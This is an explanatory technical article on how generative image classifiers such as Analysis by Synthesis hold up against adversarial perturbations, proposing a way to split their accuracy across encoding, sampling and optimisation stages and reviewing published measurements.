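# Adversarial robustness of generative classifiers: how encoding, sampling and optimisation affect it

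## What is a generative classifier, and why was it expected to resist adversarial perturbations?

A generative classifier has a probability model of each class and gives an input the label of the class whose model makes that input most probable. To sort handwritten digits, it has one model of what zeros look like, another for ones, and so on up to nine. Most image classifiers are discriminative instead: one network maps an image directly to label probabilities, without modelling how such images arise. Discriminative networks are well known to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are very small, carefully chosen changes to an image that can make the network output almost any label. In the late 2010s several researchers hoped, with reasonable grounds, that generative classifiers would resist these changes better.

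### Bayes' rule and class scores

Write x for the input and y for the label. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given the class, and gets to the label through Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x|c)\,p(c)} \;\propto\; p(x|y)\,p(y)$$

Here p(y) is how common the class is. The denominator is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is chosen, and if all classes are equally common, the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x|y). In practice, each class's score is the log-likelihood log p(x|y), or an estimate of it that is feasible to compute. The classifier needs one score per class, so the computation grows linearly with the number of classes. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen,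 Inouye and Gao, 2025) describes this as the method's main practical drawback.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) traces generative classifiers to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. Naive Bayes, the best-known version, assumes that pixels are independent of each other given the class, which is false for images. Deep learning brought better class models, first variational autoencoders, then normalising flows (invertible networks with an exact likelihood), diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise) and autoregressive models (which predict an input piece by piece). Even so, p(x|y) is much harder to learn than p(y|x), because a model of p(x|y) has to account for all 784 numbers in a digit image, while a model of p(y|x) only has to predict which of ten labels it has.

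Generative classifiers are attractive because each class model has to account for the whole input. A discriminative network can instead reach a low training loss using only a few features that happen to predict the label, including accidental ones. On Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background usually but not always matches the type of bird, Li and colleagues' generative classifier reached 79.4% accuracy on its worst group of images, while the best discriminative method reached 32.9% on its own worst group. That experiment tested robustness to a shift in the data, not to inputs chosen to cause errors. The benefit may also not extend to every generative classifier, since Chen and colleagues did not see it in their autoregressive one.

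### Latent variables and a difficult integral

Many generative models describe data through latent variables, an unobserved vector z from which the model generates the input. For a handwritten seven, z might capture slant, stroke width and whether there is a crossbar, although nobody labels these coordinates by hand. The model draws z from a simple prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution, and a decoder network turns z into a distribution over images. An image could have come from many codes, so its likelihood under a class is a sum over all of them:

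$$p(x|y) = \int p(x|z,y)\,p(z)\,dz$$

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that this integral has an exact solution if the decoder is linear and all the distributions are Gaussian. With a neural network as decoder, there is generally no formula. Averaging over random codes also works badly, because in a space of, say, 64 latent dimensions, a random code almost never decodes to anything near the given image, so nearly every term in the average contributes nothing. Finding the relevant codes calls for the posterior p(z|x,y), the distribution over codes that could have produced x. But the posterior equals p(x,z|y) divided by p(x|y), and p(x|y) is the integral that could not be computed in the first place. Inference here means finding or averaging over the relevant codes to score a class, and it is approximate in most latent-variable classifiers.

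### The variational autoencoder and the ELBO

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which pairs the decoder with an encoder. The encoder is a network that takes x and outputs, in one forward pass, a distribution q(z|x) over plausible codes, typically a Gaussian with a mean and a width for each coordinate. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO (written here for a single class, leaving out y):

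$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term, which measures how probable the original image is under the decoder's output for codes drawn from the encoder. With a Gaussian decoder, this reduces to the negative squared pixel distance between the image and its reconstruction, multiplied by a scale factor. The other part, the KL term, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative. It penalises the encoder for placing codes where the prior has little mass.

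The two men's later tutorial, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), derives exactly how far the bound falls short:

$$\log p(x) = \text{ELBO}(x) + D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

The bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, so it is exact only when the two coincide. A loose bound can be acceptable for generating images, but a classifier compares bounds across classes, and the shortfall can differ between them. Suppose an image of a 3 has a true log-likelihood of −100 under the model of threes and −105 under the model of eights, which is the correct ranking. If the shortfall is 12 for threes and 2 for eights, the bounds are −112 and −107, and the classifier outputs 8. An attacker who can widen the shortfall for the correct class can therefore cause a misclassification without finding a fault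 in the class models.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to find them

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a vector δ, taken from an allowed set, such that the classifier labels x + δ wrongly. The evaluator normally chooses the set so that no member changes the true label: a person would still read the altered 3 as a 3. In most work the set contains every change up to some size ε, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual ways to measure size:

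- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

These limits permit very different attacks, so a defence can do well under one and badly under another. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used limits of 12 pixels for L0, 1.5 for L2 and 0.3 for L∞ on MNIST, the standard set of 28×28 grey digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The L∞ limit lets the attacker shift all 784 pixels at once, which can produce a change with a Euclidean (L2) length of up to 8.4. Under the L2 limit, the attacker can shift every pixel by only about 0.05, or turn two pixels from black to white, which uses nearly the whole limit. Carlini and Wagner also caution that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

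What the attacker knows also matters. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and either queries the model many times or builds the perturbation on a substitute model and relies on it transferring to the target.

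*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard white-box attack. PGD treats the attack as an optimisation problem, searching the allowed set for the input that maximises the classifier's loss.

1. Start at a random point within distance ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
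3. Take a small step that raises the loss. Under an L∞ limit, every pixel moves by the same amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, project it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat until the loss levels off, then restart from other random points and keep the best result.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

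where Π is the projection. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary feedforward networks, where the gradient is easy to get. A generative classifier may draw random codes or run an optimiser before it gives an answer, and there a failed PGD attack may only indicate gradient masking, in which the attacker gets no useful gradient although the adversarial inputs still exist.

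### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but small networks, so researchers run attacks and report the accuracy that remains. As Croce and colleagues stress, that figure is an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. The bound can be very loose. From their own tests, Mądry and colleagues estimated that the typical L2 perturbation needed to fool their MNIST network was above 5. Schott and colleagues lowered that figure to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final decisions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most defence papers "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

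The other common measure is the median adversarial distance, which is the median across test images of the size of the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. Schott and colleagues set the distance to zero for an image that the model already gets wrong and to infinity for an image on which every attack fails. The median is then the perturbation size at which accuracy drops to 50%, and it does not depend on a chosen perturbation limit.

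The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 88% accuracy, against 77% for a generative classifier by Schott and colleagues that rounded pixels to black or white. But the generative classifier had the larger median distance, 0.44 against 0.34. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell steeply just beyond that limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and argues for plotting accuracy against perturbation size instead of quoting one number.

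### The original argument

Schott and colleagues' intuition is that an image classified as "bus" should contain the features of a bus. A discriminative network only needs evidence that separates buses from the other labels, and it does not test whether the rest of the image fits. A class model, by contrast, has to account for the whole image. Faint noise that pushes a photograph of a cat towards the label "dog" does not give the cat a dog's muzzle, so the dog model's best reconstruction should stay far from the photograph and its score should stay low.

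For a Gaussian decoder they could make part of this precise. Let G(z\*) be the decoder's output at the best code for the clean image, and σ the decoder's noise level. A perturbation of L2 length ε then lowers the true class's best score by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|G(z^*)-x\|_2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The code that fit the original input is still available after the perturbation, and its reconstruction error has grown by only a limited amount. A similar argument limits how much a wrong class's score can improve. Scores therefore change gradually with the input, whereas a standard network can switch from one confident label to another after a tiny change.

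Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, link the same hope to the "off-manifold" conjecture. Natural images of a class occupy only a thin sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values, and according to the conjecture adversarial examples lie off it. An image's likelihood under a class model is closely related to its distance from that class's manifold, so the likelihood should help identify adversarial examples. Generative classifiers also remove the ordinary classifier that earlier defences applied after using a generative model to clean up the image. Schott and colleagues point out that this ordinary classifier was as vulnerable as ever.

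Generative classifiers were also expected to avoid unwarranted confidence. Discriminative networks label some images of pure noise with near certainty. A generative model can assign such an image a low probability under every class, which seems a good reason not to classify it. But Bayes' rule alone discards this information. If the two best classes have log-likelihoods of −5,000 and −5,020, both may be extremely low, yet after normalisation the better one is favoured by odds of several hundred million to one. Designers therefore have to build in low confidence for inputs far from the data. Schott and colleagues added a small constant to each class's exponentiated score, so that the label probabilities become nearly equal when every score is tiny. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed rejecting inputs whose log-likelihood falls too many standard deviations below the training average.

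### Reasons for doubt

This reasoning assumes that the class models are accurate, and beyond handwritten digits they were not. Two of the classifiers in Li and colleagues' "deep Bayes" family classified under 50% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the team used the simpler task of distinguishing airplanes from frogs. Schott and colleagues reached 54% on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary run. A model that mislabels about half of unaltered photographs probably can't be relied on to detect missing features. The conjecture was also disputed. The deep Bayes paper cites a synthetic counterexample by Gilmer and colleagues, as well as work by Nalisnick and colleagues in which generative models failed to flag some outliers.

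Maximum-likelihood training may underuse the class information, according to a 2020 finding by Fetaya and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite. With ten equally common classes, knowing the label can improve the average log-likelihood of an image by at most log 10, about 2.3, while the total often runs to hundreds or thousands. A model can therefore describe images very well overall and still be poor at capturing the small differences that distinguish the classes.

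These classifiers also have to search for codes. Schott and colleagues dropped the encoder at test time because they expected attackers to fool it like any other neural network. Instead, they looked for the best code with random sampling followed by gradient descent. Their robustness guarantee assumes that this search finds the global optimum, and they thought it came very close because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions. The deep Bayes classifiers kept the encoder and averaged over ten sampled codes per class. Encoding, sampling and optimisation can each miss the codes that matter, and they also make the classifier hard to test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) lists the multiple models, combined losses and randomness of deep Bayes among the things that make it challenging to evaluate. RobustBench's leaderboard excludes classifiers that use randomness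 or an optimisation loop at test time, on the grounds that no standard attack reliably measures their robustness.

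## How can accuracy be divided among encoding, sampling and optimisation?

A latent-variable classifier can mislabel a perturbed image for several reasons. The encoder may produce the wrong codes, the random samples may all miss a good code, or the optimiser may stop at a poor local optimum. The class models may also rank the classes wrongly even when the search works perfectly. A single robust accuracy figure does not distinguish these cases, but an evaluator can separate them by recording the label the classifier would give if it stopped after each stage, then examining the errors that remain at the end.

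### How Analysis by Synthesis searches for codes

Schott and colleagues named their digit classifier Analysis by Synthesis, or ABS. It has one VAE per digit, ten in all, and each VAE trains only on images of its own digit. Each latent space has eight dimensions. To label an image x, ABS runs the same search under every class c:

1. Choose 8,000 random points in that class's latent space and score each one as an explanation of x.
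2. Take the best of the 8,000 as a starting point.
3. Improve it with 50 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. Only the code moves, and the decoder stays fixed.
4. Use the resulting score as the class score.

The label is the class with the highest score. Throughout the search, the score of a code z is

$$s_c(x,z) = \log p(x|z,c) - D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(z,\sigma_q^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) = -\frac{\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|z\|_2^2}{2} + \text{constant}$$

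The squared distance penalises codes whose decoded image G_c(z) differs from x, and the other penalty applies to codes far from the origin, where the prior has little mass. The constant is the same for every class, so it does not affect the label.

This is close to the ELBO, but it uses a single code instead of averaging over the encoder's distribution, and a fixed width σ_q instead of one from an encoder. Schott and colleagues made the change to keep random draws out of the score and make it easier to optimise. An ABS class score therefore measures how well the best single code explains the image, and does not reflect how many other codes would do nearly as well. Their "exact" inference (the quotation marks are theirs) means finding the highest point of this function.

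The random points are there because gradient ascent from a bad start can get stuck. In eight dimensions, 8,000 points are about as dense as a grid with three values per coordinate, so the best of them is probably only roughly right, and Adam has real work left to do. Even this coarse coverage depends on the latent space being small. The search is also expensive: one label takes 80,000 scored codes and 500 gradient steps. (The decoder's outputs at the random points don't depend on x, so a classifier could compute them once and reuse them.)

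### Putting the encoder back

ABS ignores its encoders at test time, but they still exist, because its VAEs need them for training. Schott and colleagues used them in a custom attack on ABS, to choose the wrong class towards which to push an image. A three-stage variant would therefore need no new training. For each class, it would work like this:

1. Run the class's encoder on the image, take the mean of its output distribution as a code, and score it.
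2. Score 8,000 random codes as well and keep the best code so far, which may still be the encoder's.
3. Run Adam from that code for 50 steps and keep the best code it visits.

Each stage keeps the best code found so far, so no class's score can go down. Without that rule, scores could fall from one stage to the next, making each stage's contribution to accuracy harder to measure. Adam sometimes overshoots, and on an unperturbed image the encoder's code may well score higher than all 8,000 random points.

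Published classifiers tend to use only some of these stages. The deep Bayes classifiers of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma encode and then sample. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, their released implementation has a per-class encoder that outputs the parameters for drawing random codes, and two decoders that reconstruct the image and the label from each code. The classifier in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Losalka and Black, 2018) encodes and then optimises. It uses a single VAE that gives each class a region of a shared latent space, and it chooses the class whose centre is nearest to the code produced by the encoder. If the code is too far from that centre, or the reconstruction is too far from the image, the classifier rejects the image and searches for a better code by gradient descent.

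*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) also starts from an encoder's estimate of the code, but its second stage combines sampling with optimisation. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the code a random push, follows the gradient towards codes that explain the image better, then accepts or rejects the new code with a probability that depends on how well it scores. After enough rounds, the codes behave like draws from the posterior.

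| Design | Encoder's guess | Random codes | Gradient-based refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | in training only | 8,000 per class | 50 Adam steps from the best |
| Deep Bayes | yes, per class | ten per class, from the encoder's distribution | none |
| Gaussian mixture VAE | yes, shared by all classes | none | from every class centre, for rejected images only |
| VAE with Monte Carlo refinement | yes, shared by all classes | random pushes | gradient steps between the pushes |

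### The inference gap

Write S\*_c for the best score that any code could reach for the image under class c, and s_c^k for the score that the search has reached after stage k. The inference gap is the difference between them:

$$g_c^k = S_c^* - s_c^k \ge 0$$

The classifier gets the label right when the true class outscores its rivals. For one rival, the margin after stage k is

$$m^k = s_{\text{true}}^k - s_{\text{rival}}^k = (S_{\text{true}}^* - g_{\text{true}}^k) - (S_{\text{rival}}^* - g_{\text{rival}}^k) = m^* - (g_{\text{true}}^k - g_{\text{rival}}^k)$$

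where m\* is the ideal margin, the one that perfect inference would give. So the margin at any stage equals the ideal margin minus the difference between the two gaps.

Take one perturbed image whose ideal scores are −100 for the true class and −108 for the rival:

| Stage | True class | Rival | Gap, true class | Gap, rival | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's code | −125 | −112 | 25 | 4 | −13 | wrong |
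| Best sample | −110 | −111 | 10 | 3 | 1 | right |
| After optimisation | −101 | −108 | 1 | 0 | 7 | right |
| Perfect inference | −100 | −108 | 0 | 0 | 8 | right |

The class models rank the classes correctly for this image, but the encoder causes an error because its gap is much larger for the true class than for the rival. If the gap had been 25 for both, the margin would have been 8 and the label correct. Large gaps are harmless if they are equal, so an attacker who wants to exploit the search has to make them unequal. Since a gap is never negative, the true class beats a rival whenever the true class's gap is smaller than the ideal margin between them, no matter how well the search for the rival goes.

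With ten classes, the correct class has nine rivals, and the strongest rival may change from one stage to the next. The identity holds for each rival separately, and the predicted label is correct only if all nine margins are positive.

A perturbation can change both parts of the margin. Suppose an attack reduces the ideal margin from 20 to 8, which is an effect on the class models, and also creates a gap difference of 21 at the encoder, which is an effect on the search. The drop in the ideal margin alone would not change the label, because 8 is still positive, but the gap difference alone would, because 20 − 21 = −1.

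An evaluator can measure by how much each stage shrinks a gap, even though the ideal scores, and therefore the gaps themselves, are unknown in a real experiment. In the table, the true class's score rises by 15 between the encoder's code and the best sample, so its gap shrinks by 15 whatever the ideal score is. Kuzina and colleagues relied on a similar cancellation when they compared two codes for the same image by their values of log p(x|z) + log p(z), which leaves out the intractable p(x). On MNIST, the refined codes for attacked images explained the original clean images better than the encoder's codes did.

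### What the identity assumes

Every stage has to score codes with the same function. VAE software computes the ELBO anyway, but reporting it after encoding and then switching to s_c for sampling and optimisation could make the change of formula look like a contribution from sampling. The ELBO's KL term depends on the encoder's own widths, which can differ between the encoders of different classes. In an eight-dimensional latent space, halving all the widths from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that term by about 5.4, and a shift of that size could flip the label in the example above.

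Rescaling the scores is not a problem if every stage uses the same factors. The version of ABS that rounds pixels to black or white multiplies each class's score by a learned factor between 0.96 and 1.06, so two raw scores of −100 could become −96 and −106. An evaluator therefore has to apply these factors to the scores from every stage before measuring the gaps. Classifiers that average over random codes are harder to handle, because a random estimate can exceed the value it estimates, which makes the gap negative.

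Even with a common objective, more search doesn't always give a better label. Suppose the ideal scores are −100 for the true class and −104 for a rival, and the best samples score −106 and −110, each 6 below its ideal. The label is right because the true class still scores higher. If Adam finds the rival's best code, at −104, but stays at −106 for the true class, the label becomes wrong. A better search that raised the true class's score above −104 would make it right again.

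In other cases a better search reveals an error in the model. If the ideal scores are −100 for the true class and −97 for the rival, the model scores the wrong class higher. A weak search that reaches −103 for the true class and −112 for the rival gives the right label by luck, and a perfect search gives the wrong one. A drop in accuracy from one stage to the next can therefore mean either that the search was uneven or that some of the earlier correct labels were accidental.

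### Stage accuracy

Stage accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly if inference stops after a given stage. The final accuracy is then a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate terms cancel:

$$A_{\text{opt}} = A_{\text{enc}} + (A_{\text{samp}} - A_{\text{enc}}) + (A_{\text{opt}} - A_{\text{samp}})$$

In an invented example, the three-stage classifier gets 12% of perturbed images right after encoding, 61% after sampling and 84% after optimisation. Encoding then contributes 12 percentage points, sampling 49 and optimisation 23, and the classifier still gets 16% of the images wrong.

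Each contribution is a net figure, the share of images a step corrected minus the share it made wrong. Sampling's net gain of 49 percentage points could come from correcting 51% of the images and introducing errors in 2%, or from correcting 60% and introducing errors in 11%. Since a better search for a rival can make a correct label wrong, it's worth reporting corrections and new errors separately.

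The contributions also depend on the order in which the stages are added. Suppose that Adam, started from the encoder's codes, would have reached 40% without any sampling. Optimisation would then contribute 28 points, and adding the random samples would contribute the other 44. Neither division is the only correct one. The 23 points in the original sum are what optimisation adds after sampling, with this number of samples and steps. With 800 random points instead of 8,000, sampling would probably contribute less and optimisation might contribute more.

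### Telling a failed search from a faulty model

The remaining 16% could be inference failures, model failures or a mixture. An evaluator has two things that a classifier in use would not have, the clean image and its true label, and can use them to give the true class a much better starting point:

1. Run the full search on the clean image under its true class, and store the best code.
2. Score the perturbed image under the true class with that stored code.
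3. Run Adam from there, on the perturbed image, to improve the score further.
4. Compare the result with the best score of any rival.

Suppose the ordinary search gave a score of −115 for the true class and −109 for the strongest rival. If the restart raises the true class's score to −104, the classifier picks the right label again. The original error was then an inference failure, because the ordinary search missed a code that scores at least −104.

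The robustness guarantee of Schott and colleagues depends on the same step, scoring the perturbed image with the clean image's code. The restart's initial score therefore has a guaranteed lower bound. For example, if the clean image was at an L2 distance of 3 from its reconstruction, the decoder's noise level is 1 and the perturbation has length 1.5, the score at the stored code can fall by at most 1.5 × 3 + 1.5²/2, or about 5.6. The ordinary search has no such bound because it starts from random points and may never get near the stored code.

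However, the restart helps only the true class. If the rival also had an undiscovered code worth −102, perfect inference would still give the wrong label. The evaluator should therefore search harder for the rivals too, for example by using more random points, before counting a restored label as an inference failure.

A label that stays wrong is much weaker evidence. The best code for the perturbed image may lie elsewhere in the latent space, and the search on the clean image may have returned a mediocre code. If the restart reaches only −111 against the rival's −109, another code could still score −103. Proving a model failure would require an upper bound on the true class's score over all codes, which a neural decoder doesn't generally provide.

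Suppose that, in the invented test set, restarting restores the label for 9 of the 16 points, and a longer search finds nothing better for the rivals. Those 9 points are then very probably due to inference failures, and the other 7 remain unexplained. If further searches also fail on the images behind those 7 points, a model failure becomes more likely but is still not proven.

It is uncertain how often ABS itself misses the best code. Schott and colleagues repeated their search ten times with different random seeds. Across these runs, the average L2 perturbation that their bound guarantees ABS can withstand was 0.690, with an estimated error of only 0.005. The random draws therefore probably matter little on average. But all ten searches can miss the same code, and the bound comes from searches on clean images, which no attacker has altered to mislead them.

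### The stage attacked and the stage read

The stage accuracies above came from one set of perturbed images, and their meaning depends on how the attacker made those images. If the attacker targeted the encoder, the 12% measures how well that attack worked, while the 61% and 84% partly measure transfer, meaning whether perturbations built to fool an encoder also fool a longer search. An attacker who knew about the longer search would have built different perturbations.

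The alternative is to attack each stage afresh. That gives a table with a row for each stage attacked and a column for each stage at which the evaluator reads off the label. The numbers here are again invented, and the top row repeats the earlier example:

| Stage attacked | Read after encoding | Read after sampling | Read after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 12% | 61% | 84% |
| Sampling | 35% | 22% | 58% |
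| Optimisation (full search) | 48% | 40% | 31% |

Along the top row, sampling adds 49 points and optimisation adds 23. On the diagonal, where the attacker targets the same stage that produces the label, accuracy goes from 12% to 22% to 31%, so sampling adds only 10 points and optimisation 9. The row is useful for studying how later stages repair a particular kind of damage, but only the diagonal estimates robust accuracy, because a competent attacker will target the stage that actually produces the label.

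The table can also be used to check the attacks, because the diagonal entry should be the lowest in each column. If perturbations aimed at the encoder reduce the final accuracy more than perturbations aimed at the full search, the attack on the full search is too weak, and the evaluator should at least report the lower accuracy.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) includes measurements that show how far apart the two readings can be. It tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure, usually an optimiser, at test time. One of them, AID-purifier, uses a second network that detects perturbed images. It changes each input by gradient steps to lower the detector's estimate that the image is perturbed, then passes it to an ordinary classifier. The classifiers are discriminative, so the comparison involves no class scores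 or latent codes, but it has the same form. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Classifier alone, attacked directly | With purifier, attack transferred from the classifier | With purifier, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

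On CIFAR-10, the purifier seems to raise accuracy by 6.7 points if the attacker ignores it, but it lowers accuracy by 5.5 points if the attacker takes it into account. An extra stage can evidently make a classifier less robust, perhaps because it gives the attacker something else to exploit. On SVHN, the purifier helps in both cases, but the benefit falls from 51.5 points to 18.6 when the attacker takes it into account, and the classifier it protects was already weak.

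Croce and colleagues also found a mistake that would distort the top row of such a table. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, by default returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial one or when the classifier already mislabels the image. If the source classifier is robust, transferring this output to another classifier therefore tests it on mostly clean images. One defence had an accuracy of 60.9% on transferred AutoAttack images, an apparent gain over the underlying classifier's 53.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the most damaging perturbation for every image, whether or not it had fooled the source, accuracy was 52.2% and the gain disappeared. An evaluator who tests later stages on images built against an encoder should likewise keep the failed perturbations.

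### Published measurements

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published accuracy separately after encoding, after sampling and after optimisation for a generative classifier that compares class scores. This gap seems to include E-ABS, Ju and Wagner's 2020 extension of ABS. Schott and colleagues report accuracy only after the full search. *Analysis by Synthesis* (Rauber, 2019) provides a complete reimplementation of ABS and the raw curves of accuracy against perturbation size, so measuring accuracy after each stage should at least be feasible.

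The abstract of Ju's Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, doesn't give separate accuracies for each stage either. It attributes the difficulty of classifying complex images to overpowered decoders, which can generate images unlike any in their training data, and to the need for a good measure of how similar two images are. A better search would not obviously fix these problems.

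Croce and colleagues partly separated the effects of randomness and optimisation for one of the nine defences. This defence, by Mao and colleagues, takes 40 gradient steps to adjust each image, using an objective that involves random changes to the image. It kept 58.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under direct attack, and 56.4% when the random seed was fixed. The underlying classifier kept 59.4% without any adjustment. So optimisation lowered accuracy by about 3 points, and randomness restored 2. Each version was tested against its own attack, so these differences reflect changes in both the defence and the attack.

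Kuzina and colleagues come closest to measuring accuracy stage by stage on a latent-variable model. They trained a linear classifier to predict labels from the encoder's codes, attacked the encoder and classifier together, then measured accuracy with the encoder's code and with the same code after Monte Carlo refinement. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after refinement for a given L∞ limit on the perturbation. ColorMNIST contains MNIST digits in seven colours, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

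| Task | No perturbation | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% | 5% → 19% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% | 1% → 13% |
| ColorMNIST digits | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% | 2% → 11% |
| ColorMNIST colours | 100% → 100% | 6% → 68% | 6% → 62% |

Refinement recovers some accuracy on every task under attack, but it recovers colour far better than shape. It also sharply lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, by 58 points for ColorMNIST digits. The abstract's claim that performance on such inputs does not decrease holds for reconstruction, where error on MNIST fell from 578.7 to 478.1, but not for classification. Classification probably suffers because the linear classifier was trained only on the encoder's codes, not on refined ones. A refined code can explain the image better and still be misclassified, so the gap identity can't be applied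 here. The attack was also computed without the refinement stage, so all the gains under attack are transfer results.

Ghosh and colleagues measured the optimisation stage's accuracy on images that their classifier had rejected. They perturbed MNIST digits with a one-step gradient attack on the encoder. The search through the decoder then labelled 97% of the rejected images correctly at an L∞ limit of 0.06, and 87% at 0.30. They don't give the encoder's accuracy on the same images, so it's unclear how much the search contributed to these results.

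For unperturbed images, their results do allow a comparison. The encoder alone labelled 99.67% of the 10,000 test images correctly. With the rejection rule on, 97.97% were accepted and correct, and 181 images were rejected, so the encoder must have had the right label for about 170 of those 181. The search labelled 110 of the 181 correctly. Ghosh and colleagues present this as an improvement, which is true relative to leaving all 181 unlabelled, but it is about 60 fewer correct labels than the encoder gave. The search may have rejected some of those 60 images again instead of mislabelling them.

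## What goes wrong when the encoder is attacked?

An attack on the encoder makes a class model look worse than it is, because the classifier scores the class from a bad code even if the decoder would work well with another. Most research on such attacks uses a single VAE for all classes and measures either its reconstructions or the labels that a small separate classifier predicts from the codes. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about classifiers that compare class scores.

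### Why a small change can move the code a long way

An encoder is an ordinary feedforward network, built from the same kinds of layers as an image classifier, and it has the same weakness. Near a given image, each latent coordinate responds roughly linearly to the pixels:

$$\Delta z_i \approx \sum_j J_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Here δ_j is the change to pixel j, and J_ij is how strongly coordinate i responds to it. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that they all push the coordinate the same way, and the shifts add up to ε Σ|J_ij|. If |J_ij| is 0.01 for each of the 784 pixels in a digit image and ε is 0.05, the coordinate moves by about 0.39. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.014. If the encoder's distribution has a width of 0.1 in that coordinate, the attack moves the code by about four widths with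 a perturbation whose L2 length is only 1.4.

Standard training does little to prevent this, because the ELBO evaluates the encoder only on training images. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a perfect optimum of the ELBO leaves the encoder unconstrained on all other inputs.

An attack on the encoder can lower the computed class score far more than it lowers the best score that any code could achieve. In the earlier example, a perturbation of length 1.5 could lower the true class's best score by at most about 5.6. Suppose the same perturbation moves the encoder's code so far that the reconstruction is at a distance of 6 from the image, instead of 3. With a decoder noise level of 1, the reconstruction part of the score falls by (36 − 9)/2 = 13.5. The guarantee doesn't cover this loss because it applies to the best code, which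 the encoder no longer supplies.

Some models, such as the deep Bayes classifiers, use a separate encoder for each class. If each encoder has trained only on its own digit, a 3 is outside the training data of the encoder for eights. That encoder will often produce a poor code for the 3, which widens the gap of a wrong class and happens to help the right one. An attacker can reverse this by worsening the true class's code and improving a rival's. Improving the rival's code has a limit, because the rival's gap can't fall below zero, but widening the true class's gap has no such limit.

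### The amortisation gap and the approximation gap

An encoder's bound can fall short of the true log-likelihood for two reasons, which Cremer, Li and Duvenaud separated in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). The encoder can only output distributions from a fixed family, usually Gaussians with independent coordinates, and the true posterior may not be in that family. The encoder may also choose a poor member of it. Write q for the encoder's output and q\* for the member of the family with the highest ELBO on this particular image:

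$$\log p(x) - \text{ELBO}(q) = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \text{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\text{ELBO}(q^*) - \text{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

The term "amortisation" refers to spreading the computation needed for inference over all images. One network learns to make a quick guess for any input, which avoids solving a new optimisation problem each time. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using these guesses.

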